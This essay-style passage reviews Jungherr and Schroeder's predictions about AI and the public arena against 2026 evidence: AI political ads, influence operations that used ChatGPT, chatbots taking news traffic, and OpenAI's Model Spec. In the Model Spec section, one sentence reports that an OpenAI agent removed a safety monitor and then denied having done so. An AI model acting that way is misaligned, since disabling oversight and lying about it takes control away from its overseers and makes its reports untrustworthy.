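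AI has improved greatly since 2023, and campaigns used it openly in the 2026 US midterm elections. By early October, Franz and Ridout (2026), in *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, had found many ads that did not disclose their use of AI. Later that month, Chris Walker (2026) reported in *More Than $137 Million Has Been Spent on AI-Generated Political Ads* that the vast majority of AI-generated ads came from Republican campaigns, which showed their Democratic opponents in invented scenes. Nicholas Dale Leal (2026) reported in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* that there were more than 200 such ads and that their effect on voters was still unknown.

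Franz and Ridout's figures average about $470,000 per ad. Making a video with AI costs far less, so most of the money presumably paid for showing the ads. Cheap production helps a poor challenger only if the challenger can also find an audience. In this campaign, the heaviest users of AI belonged to an established party, which could pay to reach an audience. This supports the expectation that AI will help those who already have power, but here the advantage came from advertising budgets and did not depend on people losing faith in open spaces.

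Covert campaigns also need an audience. In October 2026 OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described one Russian and one Iranian campaign whose ChatGPT accounts the company had banned. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed or republished nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets. Most of the outlets were small or midsize, but one had almost 2 million Facebook followers. The operators also generated batches of social media comments, which drew few likes, views or replies.

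The Russian operators set up a research centre in Latin America and hired local people who apparently did not know whom they were working for. These employees seem to have written much of what the centre published. The operators used ChatGPT to forge leaked documents and write scripts for audio recordings, and some of the false claims spread far enough to prompt official denials. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the operators mainly used the models to write reports to their superiors. OpenAI rated the campaign's reach at five on a six-level scale, the highest rating it had given to a campaign it disrupted.

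Other campaigns did worse. OpenAI rated a China-linked operation on X at level one because most of its posts drew little or no response. CFR, a US foreign policy think tank, reports that a Russian campaign built around an institute with a "sovereignty index" reached only the low end of level three. Ben Nimmo, who investigates such campaigns for OpenAI, told KQED in 2024 that AI helps operators produce more material but does not put it in front of people in a way that seems credible.

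These cases support the view that bots alone achieve little. They also expose a weakness in the argument about trusted outlets, because the Iranian operators gained their reach by getting past editors. If readers learn that edited publications have printed articles by invented journalists, they may trust only the largest brands, or none. OpenAI's evidence is limited because the company sees only what people do with its own models and reports only the campaigns it catches. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, accepts that AI can increase the quantity and improve the quality of foreign campaigns, but considers it an open question whether these campaigns change public opinion.

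### How an answer replaces the links

A traditional search engine answers a question with a list of links. The reader chooses one and visits the publisher's site, which can show advertising, offer a subscription and suggest another article. A chatbot or an AI search tool can read several of these pages and write a single answer. The reader may be satisfied with that answer and visit none of the pages. The publisher has then paid for the reporting, while the company that runs the chatbot keeps the reader's attention.

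Jungherr and Schroeder expect this loss to weaken the organisations that invest in finding things out, especially small ones. In an invented example, a local newspaper gets half of its visits from search and a national one gets a tenth. If chatbot answers replace three-quarters of the visits from search, the local newspaper loses 37.5 per cent of its visits and the national one loses 7.5 per cent. The local newspaper may then cut its reporting, which leaves the chatbot with less to draw on and the national one with a weaker competitor. The gap could widen further depending on which outlets a chatbot cites, since a short answer has room for fewer sources than a page of links. The pull toward the average may also make the written answers worse.

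Few people rely on chatbots for news so far. In the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), the share who used them for news every week rose from 7 to 10 per cent in a year, but only 1 per cent called them their main source. Weekly use was higher among the youngest respondents, at 17 per cent, and among people on the far left and far right, at 16 and 15 per cent. The researchers attribute the higher use at both political extremes to greater interest in news. The survey does not show that the two camps choose different chatbots or receive different answers.

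Only 4 per cent of all respondents said they always or often clicked from a chatbot to the original news source, compared with 19 per cent for search and 17 per cent for social media. This gap exaggerates the difference in behaviour, because only 9 per cent of respondents in those 27 markets used chatbots for news at all. Close to half of these users said they always or often clicked through. That share may be too high, because people can misremember their habits or give the answer that sounds responsible. The survey therefore gives no clear evidence that chatbot users rarely visit news sites. It also did not measure traffic, so it cannot show how much income publishers have lost.

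Answers to the Reuters Institute's other questions fit the idea that chatbots hold on to users' attention. The most common use, at 42 per cent, was to ask a follow-up question, which might once have led the reader to a second article. Of the chatbot users who clicked through, 51 per cent did so for more detail, compared with 59 per cent of search users. Chatbot users were more likely to click to verify the news or find out more about its source.

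The damage probably also depends on the type of journalism. In March 2026 Google showed links to articles rather than AI summaries for some searches about breaking news, but it did offer summaries for questions about the background to a story. A publisher that specialises in explanation is therefore more exposed than one that is first with the news, unless Google changes this policy.

Although chatbot use for news is still modest, the balance of power is moving in the direction that Jungherr and Schroeder predicted. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, reports that chatbots have begun to take news users from search engines. Press Gazette quotes the Reuters Institute's finding that almost all the remaining growth in online news is going to social media, video networks and chatbots. News organisations now have to reach readers through companies that decide whether to display, summarise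 or omit their work.

### What chatbots get right, and whether they persuade

Jungherr and Schroeder warned in 2023 that chatbots imitate authoritative sources without any commitment to the truth. The Brennan Center, a US law and policy institute, tested popular chatbots on false claims about elections between February and August 2026. Ahmed (2026) reports in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* that the chatbots consistently pushed back against conspiracy theories, such as those about rigged voting machines. However, most could not recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had created them themselves.

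Claims about voting machines are an easy case for chatbots because journalists and courts have rebutted them many times. A chatbot will find much less evidence about a rumour concerning one town's council. The failure with images matters because a third of the people who use chatbots for news told the Reuters Institute that they use them to judge whether a source is reliable. Someone who asks a chatbot about a suspicious photograph may get a confident wrong answer, whether the photograph is real or fake.

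Jungherr and Schroeder say little about persuasion in the article and treat the chatbot mainly as a filter that determines which facts and positions reach the user. But a chatbot can also argue. Unlike a campaign advertisement, it can ask why a voter distrusts a party, answer that objection and try again if the first answer fails. If this changes many minds, a company could influence politics without hiding any source, and a challenger with a capable model could use the same method against established parties. Which side gained would then depend on who sets the chatbot's instructions and who can get people to talk to it.

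### Personal agents

Jungherr and Schroeder saw the plugins for GPT-4, which connected OpenAI's model to other companies' services, as an early sign of where chatbots were heading. They thought the plugins were an attempt to gain the position that Apple holds on mobile phones with its App Store. The personal agents launched in 2026 go further, because they can browse the web, write messages and make purchases for their users.

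Such an agent could take over decisions that a chatbot still leaves to the reader. Someone who asks a chatbot about a rent increase has chosen the subject and may look at the sources. If an agent prepares a news summary every morning, it also selects the subjects and reads the articles. Software then visits the publisher's site in the reader's place, and it does not respond to advertising or come across another story by chance. If the agent also handles payments, it could influence which subscriptions the person keeps.

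The same agent could help people whom a feed overlooks. If one of the tenants from the earlier example tells it to deliver every notice from the tenants' association, the notices arrive even if few people respond to them. This works only for groups the user already knows about. For everything else, the company that provides the agent sets the defaults that determine who gets noticed.

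## What they predict for political competition, and who can check the AI

Jungherr and Schroeder expect feeds, AI-written content and chatbots all to move the public arena away from a "predominantly open, noisy, and sometimes offensive web" towards spaces where someone vets what appears. In politics, this would strengthen gatekeepers and weaken challengers. They present this as a danger to watch for, but allow for other outcomes. AI might make some neglected people and issues more visible, and organisations might drop tools that turn out to be useless.

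The shift would undo much of the change that Jungherr and Schroeder described with Stier in 2019, in which digital media let challengers win attention without an editor's consent. If challengers needed that consent again, they would once more have to choose between moderating and fading away. But many now have supporters who know one another and may accept neither. Jungherr and Schroeder warn that excluded groups may look for other ways to gain power. They do not specify which, but these could range from boycotts to violence.

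Even a group that isn't hidden can turn against the arena. If nobody can check how the arena works, any faction can blame it for a defeat, and people stop accepting it as fair. Such suspicions are hard to settle. Ibrahim and Girmay tested whether TikTok hid President Trump's critics, but they could rule out only large gaps in visibility.

### Which gatekeepers gain

The gatekeepers that Jungherr and Schroeder expect to gain include trusted news brands and the companies behind search engines and chatbots. Chatbots take readers from news brands, but both predictions can still come true if the big brands gain on smaller publishers while all publishers lose ground to AI companies.

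In an invented example, people spend 100 hours a week on news: 30 with national outlets, 40 with small ones and 30 on platforms and chatbots. A few years later, the figures are 25, 10 and 65. The national outlets' share of the time spent with publishers has risen from 43 to 71 per cent, although people spend less time with them. They now dominate a smaller publishing sector and depend more on the platform and chatbot companies, which have most of the audience.

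In *Artificial Intelligence and Democracy*, Jungherr (2023) argues that this would hurt challengers most because political outsiders rely for coverage on smaller publishers, which are most exposed to a loss of visits from search. He also expects new competitors to sell automatically generated news very cheaply, which would reduce journalists' pay and publishers' profits.

News organisations and AI companies operate under different restraints. Journalists learn shared norms in training, and professional boards enforce them. Platform companies want to keep users and show advertisements, and Jungherr and Schroeder see no commitment to the public arena in them. AI has brought in more such companies, including developers like OpenAI. It also shapes organisations that follow journalistic norms, such as public broadcasters and non-profits, which adopt it because they cannot recommend and moderate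 content on a large scale by hand.

This account of the companies weakens the prediction about challengers. Stronger gatekeepers hold challengers back only if they have a reason to, and a company that cares mainly about attention may be willing to promote a provocative outsider. Musk, for example, endorsed one. Jungherr and Schroeder's best counterargument is that advertisers may avoid appearing beside offensive material. That gives companies a reason to avoid some challengers, but not a general interest in protecting established parties.

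### Why transparency is not enough

Jungherr and Schroeder ask for assessability. This requires transparency, meaning that an organisation documents its own workings and rules, but outsiders must also know what to ask, and be able to test what the organisation says and object when they find a problem. Jungherr and Schroeder give the example of the newspaper rule that separates news from opinion. Editors often break it, but readers know the rule and can complain. Someone who dislikes a feed usually cannot tell which rule, if any, produced it.

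AI is hard for outsiders to check because they often do not know where organisations use it or which models they have chosen. Public debate also focuses on AI's successes and pays little attention to its failures, so people may assume that a system's output is rational and see no reason to question it.

Even when researchers know where a system operates, they may disagree about its effect because they have to choose a benchmark. Suppose a party writes 10 per cent of political posts, wins 20 per cent of the vote and fills 15 per cent of a feed. Its visibility is 50 per cent too high if it should match the party's share of posts, but 25 per cent too low if it should match its share of the vote. Choosing a benchmark therefore means judging how much visibility a party deserves. Small shifts across many systems are even harder to detect, since each ranking decision may look fair on its own.

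With deep learning, even the engineers often cannot tell which signals a model relies on. The model may have learned a coincidence that will not hold in future. It may also be optimized for a measure that differs from the real goal. For example, a platform that wants informed users but measures reading time may end up promoting long, alarming stories. The data can also carry past injustices into the model. If reporters rarely quoted women as experts, a system trained on their archives might rank women as less relevant sources.

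Companies then add safety filters, which stop a chatbot from explaining how to carry out a terrorist attack or from producing racist abuse. Jungherr and Schroeder call such interventions sensible, but they object that companies draw the line between legitimate and illegitimate political speech without democratic oversight, and often without telling anyone where it is.

Jungherr and Schroeder do not regard these problems as permanent. Outsiders could learn much of what they don't yet know about AI systems, which may be hard to understand partly because the technology is still immature. Jungherr and Schroeder want companies to open their systems to examination, and news organisations and universities to build the skills to examine them.

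European law provides part of this. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms and search engines to give approved researchers data for studying systemic risks, including risks to elections and civic debate. Such data could improve on the audits of the 2025 German election, which used test accounts and could show what a feed delivered but not why. The law does not settle which benchmark is fair. Companies can also ask to change a request that would expose trade secrets, which may include the details researchers most need.

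### OpenAI's published rules

OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in 2024, may be the most developed attempt by a company to be open about its chatbots. It is a public description of how OpenAI wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) calls it "a transparency and accountability tool" that helps people tell whether a behaviour is intended or a fault.

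The Spec ranks instructions by authority. Hard rules rank highest, and neither developers nor users can override them. Defaults, such as objectivity, rank lower, and a user can set them aside with an explicit request. A campaigner can ask for a one-sided speech, while a voter who just asks about the same party should get an impartial answer. OpenAI also promises that in its own products it will never use system messages, the background instructions a model receives, to deliberately make answers less objective. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* presented an earlier version as covering every reason for which the company intended its models to refuse a request, which is directly relevant to the worry about hidden filters.

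OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced the latest version in October 2026. This version groups the guidance under five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a model may argue from a particular perspective if a user asks, but should not adopt one based on a guess about what the user would like to hear. Models that followed this rule would be less likely to create the personal echo chambers that Abiri fears.

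Publishing the Spec does not ensure that OpenAI's models follow it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that OpenAI admits its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. A week earlier, the company had disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied having done so. OpenAI went beyond documentation in March by releasing tests that compare its models' behaviour with the Spec. But the Spec describes only the model, and what a user can do also depends on monitoring and the enforcement of usage policies.

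The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compares the old and new versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and finds another weakness. He complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so do not show what the model should do in difficult cases. In politics the difficult cases matter most. How a chatbot will summarise a new movement that most established sources call extremist is much harder to predict than whether it will refuse to plan an attack.

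Mowshowitz also reports that the order of authority is essentially the same as before, with the Spec as the only source of top-level rules. OpenAI's staff can propose changes and the company collects public comments, but people inside OpenAI approve the final text. Outsiders still have no vote on the rules, but they can now read and criticise many of them, which makes the rules easier to assess.

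### Biasing AI on purpose

Besides checking AI systems, Jungherr and Schroeder suggest that designers could deliberately bias them towards the functions of the public arena, such as making a society visible to itself. They adapt an idea from the sociologist Elena Esposito, that the trouble with AI may be too little bias towards human goals.

A platform could, for instance, reserve one in ten of the posts it shows users for accounts with few followers. The tenants in the earlier example would benefit, but so would a small group that wants to abolish elections. Someone would have to decide whether both deserve the help. Jungherr and Schroeder therefore say that society must first agree on which biases are beneficial, and they call this a social and political challenge more than a technical one. They do not explain who would negotiate the agreement or what a platform should do without one.

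OpenAI prefers to avoid such a role. In its March article, OpenAI argues that if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey by its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". But leaving the arena's functions out of a system's goals is also a political choice, and even a default of objectivity requires judgments about which sources to trust and which disputes are still open.

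### Fear of AI as a source of control

Jungherr has continued this line of work mostly without Schroeder. A University of Bamberg news list of his publications, which runs to September 2025, includes no later joint article. In his own work, he adds that regulation and public fear could also lead to stronger control.

Jungherr's 2023 framework extends beyond the public arena to people's ability to govern themselves, equality between groups, elections, and the competition between democracies and autocracies. In it, Jungherr also qualifies the joint article by pointing out that most people do not follow the news closely and rely on mental shortcuts and the people around them to form political judgments, so a change in their feeds need not change how they vote. He still asks for regular outside audits of what platforms promote and mute.

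Jungherr discusses the danger of overreacting to disinformation in *Foundational questions for the regulation of digital disinformation* (2024). When a law makes platforms remove falsehoods, someone must decide what is false, and in practice claims are often treated as false if they contradict the government or recognised experts. That is usually reasonable, but during a crisis the authorities may be wrong, and critics then lose the chance to say so. Jungherr adds that the debate concentrates on foreign agents and ordinary users, while domestic politicians who spread falsehoods and news media that amplify them get less attention. He wants anyone who proposes restrictions to show that disinformation does more harm than the restrictions would.

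His own argument about AI would probably not meet that standard. The 2024 article cites his two 2023 articles when it mentions fears about what AI will do to democracy and online debate, then calls many such fears speculative and possibly overblown. In the 2023 framework, Jungherr defended speculation, arguing that data about the past cannot reveal how democracy will change. The two positions are compatible if researchers use speculation to decide what to monitor and lawmakers wait for the results.

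In *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns*, Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke (2026) examine several questions, including whether fear of AI increases the demand for control. They ran three studies with more than 7,600 Americans in April and June 2024. In the first, 1,199 people judged examples of AI being used to run campaigns, reach voters or deceive them. Deception worried people most. Some 76 per cent were worried about fake grassroots support on social media, compared with 50 per cent for using AI to allocate a campaign's resources. But automated conversations with supporters, which the researchers counted as routine campaign work, worried 68 per cent, almost as many as deceptive robocalls.

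The second study randomly assigned 1,985 people to read about one of the three uses or to read nothing. Among those who read about deception, 38 per cent supported a complete stop to AI development and use, compared with 29 per cent of those who read nothing. They were also more likely to feel they were losing control over their own lives. Their views of the parties and of the fairness of elections did not change significantly.

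For the third study, Jungherr and colleagues recruited 4,451 Democrats, Republicans and independents and told some of them that candidates from one of the two parties had used AI to deceive. Supporters of both parties recognised their own side's deception as a breach of norms, but opinions of the accused party did not fall substantially, even among its opponents. Among Democrats, support for a halt to AI rose whichever party was accused. A party that deceives voters with AI may therefore gain an advantage while the AI industry takes the blame.

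News coverage could strengthen this effect. The researchers found that 64 per cent of 3,333 news articles about AI in US elections dealt with deception, and only 9 per cent with campaign operations or contact with voters. Readers therefore mostly learn about the use that makes them favour restrictions. The experiments measured only immediate reactions to a single short text, in a very polarised country. The researchers also caution that public support for restrictions may not lead to laws, and give US gun control as an example.

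The studies show that dislike of deceptive campaign AI leads people to want limits on AI. In their 2023 article, Jungherr and Schroeder expected people to seek out vetted media instead, but the studies didn't ask respondents whether editors should have more power. The form of regulation would determine who gains. A halt to development would weaken the AI companies, while a duty to police political content would make them stronger gatekeepers, the outcome Jungherr warned about in 2024.

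### Rival accounts

Habermas and his followers want to keep the standard for debate that Jungherr and Schroeder leave out. Habermas thinks the media's power is legitimate only if the media stay independent of politics and business and regulate themselves by their own norms. Jungherr and Schroeder concede that platforms and AI companies fail this test. They reply that societies must publicly negotiate the conflict between commercial interests and the arena's functions.

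A Habermasian could answer that this negotiation over how to bias AI already requires a standard for telling a fair agreement from one that the loudest or richest side has imposed. Exclusion raises the same problem, because the framework describes a hidden tenants' group and a hidden extremist group in the same terms, although the difference matters to anyone designing a filter. Jungherr and Schroeder can fairly respond that researchers can measure who gets seen without settling these questions, but this still leaves their approach a weaker guide to reform than to measurement.

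Optimists expect AI to give citizens more power. OpenAI argues for AI that many people can use, understand and help to shape, so that its benefits, and control over it, are not limited to a few. The company has an interest in this view, but Jungherr and colleagues offer some independent support. They point out that AI lets ordinary supporters make nearly professional campaign material and helps campaigns with few staff and little money draft texts, sort donor lists and answer volunteers' questions.

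Material that is easy to produce with AI still needs an audience, as the influence campaigns that OpenAI exposed show. Organising depends less on having an audience. In the 2019 account of how challengers rise, the first step is winning attention and the next is building a movement or party. The article on AI is mostly about the first step. AI could make it harder for a new group to get noticed but easier for the group to run itself once people have joined. Whether the group gains overall would depend on which of these had been holding it back. Germany's Pirate Party had already won attention and seats when it fell apart. Better software might have helped its members draft policies on subjects other than the internet, but it could not have given them leaders they were willing to follow.
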